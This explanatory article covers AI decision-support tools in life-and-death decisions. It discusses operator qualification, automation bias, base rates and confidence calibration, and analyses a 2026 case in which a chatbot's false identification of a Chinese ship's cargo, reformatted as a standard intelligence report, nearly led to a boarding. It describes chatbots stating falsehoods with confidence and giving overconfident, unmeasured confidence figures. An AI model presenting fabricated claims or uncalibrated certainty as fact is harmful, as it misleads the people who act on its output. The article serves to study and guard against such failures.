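# Unqualified operators and AI tools in life-and-death decisions

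## AI decision support and what makes an operator qualified

AI decision support is software that analyses information or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use it to find targets, hospitals to read scans, and government offices to sort contracts and draft policy. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, groups what these tools do by function. A tool may describe a situation by filtering and flagging reports, forecast what comes next, or recommend a course of action, such as attacking a particular target. Some products do all three.

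Computers have advised people for decades. Older expert systems applied rules that specialists wrote by hand, and could only handle questions their builders had foreseen. Newer tools use machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from data, and increasingly large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Anyone can ask a chatbot about any subject in ordinary words. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed the military products on offer and found proposals for tasks including mapping friendly and enemy forces, pairing weapons with targets and forecasting political unrest. They expect operators to use such general-purpose tools for tasks on which nobody has tested them. They are most sceptical of forecasts about people, because uprisings, unlike weather, don't follow well-understood physical laws or generate huge amounts of data.

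### Support and autonomy

An autonomous system carries out the action itself once someone has switched it on. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can work as decision support or autonomously. In manual mode it detects and selects a target and a human operator decides whether to fire, while in auto-fire mode it engages the target without waiting for the operator. Blanchard and Bruun take this to suggest that whether a system counts as autonomous depends more on how a unit configures and commands it than on the hardware. In medicine, software that reads a heart trace and suggests a diagnosis to a doctor is decision support, while an implanted defibrillator is autonomous because it detects a dangerous rhythm and delivers a shock without anyone's approval. Autonomy doesn't require AI, and some writers class landmines as autonomous weapons.

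An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by a support tool does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is the safeguard, so whether the mistake leads to harm depends heavily on who he or she is.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support. They think the presumption behind this gap, that decision support tools preserve human judgment, is wrong. By the time a commander sees a ranked list of options, the ranking has already shaped the choice. The European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military uses, puts less weight on the distinction between making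 decisions and supporting them. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations using certain high-risk systems must tell the people affected that they are subject to the system, whether it makes decisions about them or only assists in making them.

### From question to review

A decision made with AI support passes through six steps. Rosen and Anderson-Samways invent a targeting case that fills in most of them.

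1. Question. The operator is the person who puts the question to the tool and reads its output. In the invented case, intelligence analysts ask for the targets in an area, in order of priority.
2. Output. The tool returns a ranked list that draws on intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The developer, which built the tool, has much to do with how good this is.
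3. Report. An operator turns the output into something other people can use. Here a targeting analyst picks one entry, asks the tool for ways to strike it, and takes the options to the commander.
4. Approval. The decision-maker is the person with the authority to order the action. New intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, and the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the target's escape against the added danger to civilians.
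5. Action. A crew fires, or in a civilian case an agency stops a payment. The people who do this may never have seen the output.
6. Review. The organisation that deployed the tool compares the result with the output and tells the developer about any fault.

Under the AI Act, the developer is usually the "provider", and the organisation using the tool is the "deployer". Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider.

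Blanchard and Bruun describe targeting as a repeating cycle of setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Support tools can appear in every phase, though they regard meaningful help with the goals as mostly an aspiration. One strike may therefore involve several questions and several outputs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that where several tools feed one process, an error in one can cascade through all the planning.

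Such an error can easily get through when an answer is written up as a report. An operator reading the answer in a chat window knows that a chatbot produced it. Once someone has rewritten it in the standard format, the next reader cannot tell unless the report records its provenance, meaning where each claim came from and which tools and people handled it. In the spring of 2026, the US military prepared to act against a Chinese ship based on a false intelligence report made with AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

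Many organisations rely on human approval, or a "human in the loop", to catch what earlier steps missed. A person must confirm an AI recommendation before anyone acts on it, though this rule by itself doesn't require much thought from the person. The ICRC describes someone who launches an attack solely on a tool's output as a "human rubber stamp". But international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to judge whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment.

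### How a budget decision kills

The same six steps can happen in a finance ministry. An official asks an AI tool which programmes to cut, a colleague writes up the list, a minister approves it, and an agency stops the payments. People can die as a result, even though nobody targeted them.

Care is the most direct route. If a rural clinic closes, the ambulance has further to go, and some patients don't get the first-hour treatment that would have saved them. Income works more slowly. A household that loses a benefit may ration insulin or leave the heating off in January. The state also pays for safety measures that people notice only when they fail, such as mine inspections, flood defences and clean water in hospital pipes.

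A budget cut may add only a tiny risk for each person and still cause many deaths. If it affects two million people and raises each one's chance of dying in a given year by 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 200 deaths a year. Death certificates won't list the cut as a cause. Reviewing such a decision is much harder than reviewing an air strike, where investigators can visit the site and count the dead. Deaths from the cut appear only in statistics, they may come years later, and other causes are always present.

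Refusing to cut anything can also lead to deaths, because money saved on a useless contract can pay for nurses. But it is hard to tell a useless contract from one that keeps patients alive, and a short description of each may not be enough.

### What "qualified" means

An operator is qualified for a task when they have the domain competence, tool competence and authority it requires, and strength in two of these does not make up for lacking the third.

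Domain competence means knowing enough about the subject of a decision to notice when an answer is implausible. A good part of it is knowing base rates, or how common the target is among all the cases examined. Suppose 1 cargo ship in 1,000 carries weapons parts, and a tool flags 95% of the ships that carry them and 5% of the ships that don't. Out of 1,000 ships, the tool will probably flag the one carrying weapons parts and about 50 others, so a flagged ship has roughly a 2% chance of carrying them. An operator who knows the 95% figure but not how rare such cargo is could easily read a flag as near-certainty.

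Tool competence means knowing what a given AI tool does well, how it fails and how to check it. Operators need to know this for each task they use the tool for. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, borrows the term "functional specificity" from research on automation to describe the idea that people should trust particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. A lawyer might reasonably rely on a tool to summarise a contract but still look up every case the tool cites.

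Authority is the right, given by an office, a law or a superior, to do the task. An operator may need it to enter secret data or to issue a report. Someone whose job is to check outputs also needs the power to reject them.

The AI Act comes close to this definition. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the tool, though some evidence suggests it should. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered quiz questions with AI help. A team's skill at the questions did not predict its skill at using the AI. Teams of middling skill best balanced accepting and rejecting the AI's advice, while one strong team ignored too much good advice and one weak team took too much bad advice. A quiz is very different from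 the work of a targeting cell, so this evidence is at most suggestive, but it counts against assuming that an expert in the subject will use the tool well.

Four people show where the definition bites.

An economist who has never used a chatbot has to use one to estimate what will happen if the government ends a heating subsidy. She has the authority and knows the subject. She would catch an absurd figure at once, but she might miss a wrong one that looks right. Probasco and colleagues point out that language models state falsehoods confidently and can fabricate justifications that fit what the user expects. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) treats checking only for plausibility as a distinct failure, alongside blanket trust and blanket rejection. Her expertise helps her judge whether a figure is plausible, but she is unqualified for this task until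 she learns to trace a figure to its source.

A programmer new to health care may understand the AI tool but not the decisions it is used for. He may know that a model can lose track of a long document, and he can test his instructions on a sample before running them on everything. But if the tool marks a contract for "water treatment services" as dispensable, he may not know that hospitals treat their water to keep out the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. His tests won't reveal the mistake, because they only check whether the tool follows his instructions, and the instructions are wrong. In 2025, a software engineer without a health-care background used a language model to pick out contracts for cancellation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

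The hardest unqualified operator to spot is probably a trained analyst working outside her speciality. She may have spent ten years on armoured vehicles, passed the course on the tool and have the authority to issue reports. If she is then asked about chemical precursors, her credentials are the same and her colleagues will read her report as they always do, but she isn't qualified to answer the question. She doesn't know what a normal shipment of precursors looks like, and she may also be less competent with the tool, since one that summarises vehicle sightings well may do badly on chemistry.

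An elected leader may have full authority to decide but neither kind of competence. Such a leader can still be fit to decide. Leaders often approve things they could not have worked out themselves, and this can go well when qualified people have handled the question, the output and the report. But a leader who personally asks a chatbot whether to strike is both operator and decision-maker, which removes the steps at which somebody else might have caught a mistake.

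Hardly anyone will pass on all three counts, but a second person can often supply what the operator lacks. The economist can work with someone who knows the tool, and the programmer with a hospital manager, provided that both people in each pair see the output itself and not just a summary. The analyst's case is harder, because someone first has to notice that she needs help.

Probasco and colleagues propose a formal qualification for military operators that includes classroom study, practice and, where lethal decisions are involved, a tailored examination. The unit commander would then grant a designation matching the operator's role. This process would establish that the operator is competent with the tool and authorized to use it, but it would not help the analyst with her chemistry unless the designation also named the subjects it covers.

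### Trusting a tool too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It can mean acting on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a building the tool listed as a target although the live video shows children in the yard. It can also mean missing what the tool did not flag, as when a radiologist misses a tumour because the software did not mark it. The ICRC considers the tendency especially pronounced under stress, which is present in most settings where armed forces would use these tools. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the Act, which mentions the bias by name, requires providers to enable awareness of it. They call the division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric.

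Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting an automated output that deserved to be trusted. A dam manager makes this mistake if he ignores a flood forecast from a model with an excellent record because its last warning was a false alarm. Algorithm aversion gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps wrongly. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Teams failed to adopt correct advice far more often, 64.5% of the time, when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer.

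Calibrated reliance means following a tool as often as its accuracy on the task justifies. For example, an analyst might spot-check a tool's translations, which have a good record, but redo its casualty estimates, which don't.

Rejecting a tool's outputs at the right frequency helps only if the operator can tell which ones to reject. If a tool is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, someone who always follows it will also be right 90% of the time, but someone who reverses a random tenth of its answers will be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a stricter standard, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. By that standard, a person who accepts everything from an accurate tool is merely complying and adds nothing as a safeguard, even though the results may be good.

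*From Process to Evidence* reduces the stricter standard to two rates, how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Researchers can measure both in an experiment, where they know the right answers. To find out whether the advice changed a person's mind, they also need the answer the person gave before seeing it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that researchers cannot infer reliance when this first answer matches the advice. An operator who goes to the tool before forming a view leaves no first answer, and a later reviewer will find it hard to tell whether the operator checked the output or just passed it on.

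## The Chinese ship incident of 2026 and the checks that could have caught it

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, armed Americans nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of an intelligence report whose chatbot origin was hidden. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September 2026, and nearly everything public about the incident comes from their article.

### What CNN's sources described

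The incident began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews recounts that the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard official intelligence report, and circulated it.

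The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

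CNN quotes the view that the report "almost started a war". That may be right, but Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that there isn't enough public evidence to say whether boarding the ship would have led to a clash. It might have ended in an angry protest from Beijing and an embarrassed apology.

### What is still unknown

Many outlets carried the story, but they all repeat a single CNN account based on anonymous sources. Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon responded to CNN's requests for comment.

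The closest thing to an official response so far is a letter from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asking the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), published by the Azerbaijani news agency Report two days after CNN's story, adds that the request also covers similar undisclosed cases. The letter doesn't confirm the incident. In the passage quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the senators cite "a public report" and refer to a "potential" hallucination, the usual term for a falsehood that an AI system presents as fact. As of early October 2026, no inspector general had published findings.

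CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The retellings also disagree about who combined the open and secret material, a detail that affects which check failed. In most, the chatbot did, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave it the mixture. An analyst who supplied the intercepts could have reread them, but if the chatbot fetched them from a government database, the analyst may never have seen the material behind its answer.

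The reports also disagree about how the error came to light. Perfil reports that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the turning point came when officials learned that the claim was AI-generated. Perfil's version would show that checking sources worked, while Engadget's would suggest that a label could have stopped the operation much earlier. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, is probably right that CNN's article doesn't settle how the error was found.

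Details of the incident have also changed in the retelling, which can exaggerate a claim even without a chatbot. CNN's "components of a nuclear weapons program" became "nuclear arms on board" in the headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*.

### Was the analyst unqualified?

Nobody has published anything about the analyst's training, speciality or experience. The job's requirements are still worth examining, because what the analyst probably lacked depends on which version of events is true.

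The most obvious explanation is that the analyst didn't understand the tool, since someone who knew how chatbots fail would not normally let one identify a cargo and then issue the result unverified. Lack of time could lead to the same bad report, even from an analyst who knew how to check the answer. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to publish quickly. TechRadar notes that there is no information on which checks anyone applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation, or on whether the analyst knew of the error.

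Domain competence may have been missing as well. Many goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, such as vacuum pumps, which are used in food packaging and uranium enrichment. You can rarely tell from a line on a manifest which use the buyer intends, and it takes a specialist to know what else should be in the shipment. American intelligence made a similar mistake in 2002, when the CIA judged that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enrichment centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets, but their view did not prevail.

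Nothing suggests that the analyst lacked the authority to issue reports. But if the analyst pasted secret intercepts into a commercial chatbot, they plainly had no authority to do that, however much they knew about ships or software.

Keating thinks the episode looks like a textbook case of automation bias. It may well be, but confirming that would require knowing whether the analyst relied on the chatbot more than its record justified, and neither the chatbot nor its record is public. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, offered Keating a more modest reading. She argues that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on.

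Her point applies even more strongly to the people who received the report. A commander could have been very skilled with AI tools and still had no occasion to use that skill, because nothing in the report indicated that one had been used.

### How the standard format hid the chatbot

Putting the chatbot's answer into a standard report hid its source. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, calls this a kind of laundering of authority, because the finding had passed through an analyst and come through the channel that normally carries reliable information. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it that way.

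It was reasonable for the report's readers to trust its format. A standard format saves time because readers can assume that certain work lies behind it. An officer who gets forty reports a day can't investigate each one, and for decades a well-formed report was decent evidence that a trained person had spent some hours on the question. A language model can produce the same format in seconds from any content, so the format is no longer evidence that someone did the work.

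A second problem is that American analytic standards require analysts to separate what their sources reported from what they themselves conclude, and a chatbot's identification of a cargo is neither. Depending on how the analyst labels it, readers could mistake it for something an intercept contained or for the conclusion of a person who weighed the evidence. Rewriting can also remove doubts. If a chatbot answers that the goods "could be consistent with" centrifuge parts, a second request for a crisp official summary might turn this into a flat statement. Whether that happened here is unknown.

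A specific provenance label would restore some of what the format removed. For example, the report could have said, "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest reporting and two intercepts. No analyst has checked the identification against the manifest." Anyone deciding whether to launch aircraft would very likely have asked for the manifest first.

A bare "AI-assisted" stamp would help much less. The analyst used AI both to identify the cargo and to lay out the report. Using it for layout was probably harmless in itself, but the stamp would look the same if AI had done only the layout. The stamp would also soon appear on so many reports that readers would stop noticing it. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI service, within five months, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for still wider use.

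Even a specific label has weaknesses. A hurried analyst who has to write the label may leave it off or claim a check that never happened. Software can automatically attach the tool's name and the sources it retrieved, but someone who copies a paragraph into a briefing slide will leave the label behind. Some readers will also overreact and discard a correct finding because a chatbot helped produce it. The Pentagon's principles already call for AI systems to be traceable, as Schuler notes, but CNN's sources say a single standard for verifying what the systems produce is missing.

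### Going back to the manifest

As soon as the answer appeared, the analyst could have done the simplest check, which was to look for the line in the manifest that supported it.

The analyst would break the claim into parts ("this item, in this quantity, for this buyer, has this use") and look for each one in a document that the chatbot did not write, rather than only asking whether the answer seems reasonable. If the manifest lists industrial valves and the answer refers to centrifuge parts, some other evidence has to connect the two, perhaps an intercept that names the buyer. The analyst would then open the intercept. An unsupported claim fails this check within minutes.

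According to CNN, the analyst asked about intelligence *reporting* on the ship's manifest, so the manifest itself may have been in Hawaii or in someone else's files. Checking it would then have required a phone call or a request to the office that held it. If nobody could produce the manifest, the honest report would have been that the cargo was unidentified.

Asking a chatbot to explain itself is a poor check. In this case, the explanation would have come from the same system that had just got the cargo wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies from the previous decade and found that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals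 who know little about AI. Effort spent on verification seemed to reduce complacency, so the review recommends designs that push people to check for themselves. The studies come from fields as different as psychology and human factors engineering, so they are a weak basis for estimating the size of the effect in an intelligence office, but its direction fits this case.

### Answering before the chatbot does

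Another check is for the analyst to read the manifest reporting and write down what the cargo appears to be, and how sure they are, before asking the chatbot. If the chatbot's answer differs, the difference is on record and somebody has to explain it.

This order matters because people tend to stop thinking once they have an answer. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender". An analyst who has already worked through the manifest has at least thought it through once.

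Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut carbohydrates and keep the flavour, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait, or click a button before the advice appeared. Together, these obstacles reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing it with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so people may not choose to use them. The benefit was greater among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The participants were members of the public making low-stakes choices about food, and the main result pools all three obstacles, so the study only partly supports having people commit to an answer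 before they see the advice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading animal X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the tool's were less likely to agree with the tool afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording the provisional finding did not slow them down.

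So committing to an answer first doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. It can just make them more stubborn, which helps only when the advice is wrong. A more stubborn analyst would have prevented the dangerous boarding of the ship, but might let a real shipment through when the chatbot is right. The method works best if a disagreement automatically sends the question to someone else, so that neither the analyst's first guess nor the chatbot's answer is accepted by default.

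It also does little for an analyst who suspects the ship from the start. Defense One reports on a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' agreeable tone can give users false confidence and keep them within their existing biases. An analyst who writes down "possibly nuclear" and then asks a chatbot whether the cargo could be nuclear has committed to a judgment first, but may still get a confident yes.

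### A second reader who has not seen the answer

Someone with no stake in the first answer is more likely to catch that. Before the report goes out, a colleague reads the manifest reporting and the intercepts, without seeing the chatbot's answer or the draft, and answers the neutral question "What is this ship carrying?" If the colleague says "pumps, probably for a dairy", the report is held back.

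The usual practice of passing a finished draft to a reviewer is much weaker than having two people work separately, because the reviewer reads the conclusion first and then sees the evidence in its light. Suppose, hypothetically, that an analyst misses a chatbot's error 20% of the time, and so does a colleague working separately. Both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that the colleague sees the analyst's draft and goes along with it half the time. When the analyst has missed the error, the colleague now misses it 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Both therefore miss it 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6), three times as often as when the same two people work separately.

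The 4% figure depends on the two readers failing for unrelated reasons. If the manifest reporting from Hawaii was garbled, both would be wrong, and only the original document could correct them. A colleague who asks the same chatbot barely counts as a second reader. Using a different chatbot isn't safe either, because the two may share much of their training data, and agreement between them would make everyone harder to correct, as happened to the quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

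Radiology has long used second readers. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and send disagreements to a third reader or a panel. Cargoes are less uniform than mammograms, and the intelligence on the next ship may look quite different. The practice therefore shows that large organisations can afford second readers more than it shows how many errors those readers would catch in cargo assessments.

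### When a check is worth its cost

No organisation can run all these checks on every AI answer. TechRadar reports that GenAI.mil received tens of millions of prompts in five months. Checking 20 million answers at $20 of staff time each would cost $400 million, and most of those answers probably concern things like the wording of an email.

A simple rule sorts them. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss if someone acts on it when it is wrong, and *c* the cost of the check. If the check catches every error, it pays when

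*p* × *L* > *c*.

Real checks miss some errors. A check that catches a share *d* of errors is worth doing when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. The loss *L* can be measured in lives instead of money, as long as *c* is in the same unit.

The first case is routine, and its figures are invented. A chatbot translates a port notice with a 5% chance of a meaningful error, which would waste $200 of somebody's time. The expected loss is $10, so a $20 check isn't worth it, even if it never fails.

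For the ship, suppose the chance of error is again 5%, and boarding the wrong ship would cost $20 million in wasted operations and diplomatic repair, without any shooting. If a blind second reader and a search for the manifest cost $2,000 and together catch 80% of errors, they prevent an expected loss of $800,000 (0.05 × 0.8 × $20 million), or 400 times their cost. The 5% is a guess, but the check would break even at an error rate of just 1 in 8,000 ($2,000 ÷ $16 million), and nobody has shown that a chatbot identifies cargo that reliably. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

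The same figures can show when to stop adding checks. If each further check is independent and catches 80% of what the earlier ones missed, a second check is worth about $160,000, a third $32,000, a fourth $6,400 and a fifth $1,280, which is less than it costs. In practice the limit would come sooner, because there are only so many independent ways to check one manifest.

Delay is the strongest objection to checking, and the rule can account for it. Suppose the check takes six hours, the ship has a 10% chance of getting out of reach in that time, and letting a real nuclear shipment escape would cost $50 million. The report is right 95% of the time, so waiting has an expected cost of $4.75 million (0.95 × 0.1 × $50 million). The check saves only $800,000, so on these numbers the commander should board without checking.

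The risk of war or a faster check could change this answer. If a mistaken boarding has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a conflict that costs $100 billion, the expected loss from a mistake rises by $100 million, to $120 million. The check then saves $4.8 million, slightly more than it costs, but this result depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. If one hour is enough for the check and the chance of losing the ship in that time is 1%, waiting costs $475,000 and the check is worthwhile even with no risk of war.

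The analyst who asked about the manifest may not have known that a boarding would follow, and the $2,000 check might have been excessive for a background note. The stakes rose when somebody began planning an interception. By then the report had passed from the person who knew where the claim came from to people who knew how much depended on it but not that it came from a chatbot. A fixed rule for analysts can't deal with this, so anyone who proposes a more serious use for a report than its author intended must have a new duty to check it.

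Chip.pl notes that people were involved throughout. A person asked the question, others prepared the operation, and people also found the error and stopped it. Human approval formally worked, but aircraft were already in the air and there was little time to read carefully. The officers planning the interception could have asked for the manifest when they asked for the aircraft. A boarding team takes hours to get ready, and an analyst could have spent those hours investigating the cargo without delaying the operation.

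## How people misread what an AI tool tells them

The chatbot in the Chinese ship incident gave a wrong answer, but people can also misread a tool that works as intended, by taking its output as the answer to their question when the software has computed something else. For example, a customs officer may want to know whether a container holds weapons parts, while the software computes how closely the container's paperwork resembles that of containers that held them.

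### When a flag isn't a finding

Screening tools flag cases that match a pattern, and people who see a flag tend to think the case is probably a real one. When real cases are rare enough, as with the ships carrying weapons parts, a flagged case is probably a false alarm.

Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the share of illicit cargoes that the tool flags, and *f* the share of innocent cargoes that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are true is

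*b* × *h* ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Suppose 10,000 cargoes pass through a port and one is illicit. An AI tool catches 99% of illicit cargoes and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. It will almost certainly flag the illicit cargo, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged cargo is illicit is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, or about 1%.

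The seller could truthfully advertise this tool as 99% accurate, since it sorts 99% of cargoes correctly, but software that never flagged anything would sort 99.99% of them correctly.

The tool is still useful because it has cut the search from 10,000 cargoes to about 100, but the harm comes when somebody skips investigating those 100. The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence* describes this kind of tool as pointing analysts towards places that need further investigation.

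The same flag can be much more likely to be correct in another setting. If informants have already narrowed the search to a group in which 1 cargo in 100 is illicit, a flagged cargo has a 50% chance of being illicit. If a tool's good reputation comes from its use on suspicious ships, a much larger share of its flags may therefore be false when its owner runs it on all shipping.

Someone who knows the field can spot this misreading. Even specialists may not know the base rate well, since customs services mostly know about the smuggling they caught, but a rough figure is often enough. Whether 1 cargo in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 is illicit, the chance that a flag is correct is 9% at most, which is too low to justify boarding a ship on the flag alone.

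### What moving the threshold does

Many tools give each case a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a case gets a flag. These invented figures show what the choice does at the same port:

| Threshold | Illicit cargoes caught | Innocent cargoes flagged | False alarms per 10,000 cargoes | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 10% | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
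| Medium | 99% | 1% | about 100 | 1% |
| High | 90% | 0.05% | about 5 | 15% |

Even at the high threshold, most flags are false, and the port now has a 1 in 10 chance of missing the illicit cargo. The right threshold depends on what the port does after a flag. Checking the paperwork again takes little effort, so a port with enough clerks might choose the medium threshold or even the low one. If the port responds by sending armed people onto the ship, a 15% chance that the flag is correct is still a poor basis for doing so.

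The person who sets the threshold may be a contractor who has never met the people reading the flags. If the contractor lowers it from medium to low and the number of flags rises tenfold by the next day, a commander who sees only the daily count could easily conclude that smuggling has surged. Knowing a lot about smuggling wouldn't necessarily prevent this mistake. The commander would need enough tool competence to ask what the threshold is, who last changed it and how many false alarms to expect.

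### Confidence that nobody has measured

An AI tool may show a figure such as 92% next to its answer. Most readers will take this as the chance that the answer is right. That reading is correct only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 92 of every 100 answers it marks 92% are right. Someone has to test whether this is so. An image classifier's score, for example, comes from a calculation that ranks possible labels, which doesn't guarantee that the score matches how often the labels are right.

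A chatbot's figure is even further from a measurement. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a user asks a language model how confident it is, the reply is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often it is right. The paper is a position paper promoting another kind of model for numerical work, so it is not neutral, but tests partly support its claim.

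*ConfidenceBench* (Ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models released in 2025 and early 2026, and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions included spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from particular places in famous books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 on that question if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who picks one of the four options at random and states 25% every time averages 0.1875.

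Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, scoring 0.103 each (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all the probabilities it gave were either around 25% or at least 80%. It was one of the most recent Google models in the test, so a newer model's probabilities aren't necessarily more reliable.

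The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a better score does not always mean better calibration. A model that always states 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser. The paper's claim that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated is also weakly supported, because the two models it compares have the same score to three decimal places. But Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question. The chance that an answer given with 90% confidence is right can evidently be quite different for different chatbots.

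Small models seem to be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models small enough to run on a good laptop give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a confidence percentage, whether or not they are right. An office that runs such a model on its own computers to protect secrets would get nearly worthless percentages.

Models may be able to give better confidence figures. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but the confidence that the models stated was almost unrelated to it. The similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The researchers could make the stated figure follow the signal more closely by adjusting the internal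 activity, which someone typing into a commercial chatbot can't do.

An operator can check a tool's stated certainty by testing it on past questions with known answers. Suppose the tool marks 50 answers as about 90% certain and 30 of them are right. Its "90%" then means something like 60%, though with so few questions the true rate could be about 14 percentage points higher or lower. The result also applies only to the kind of question tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle with some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image.

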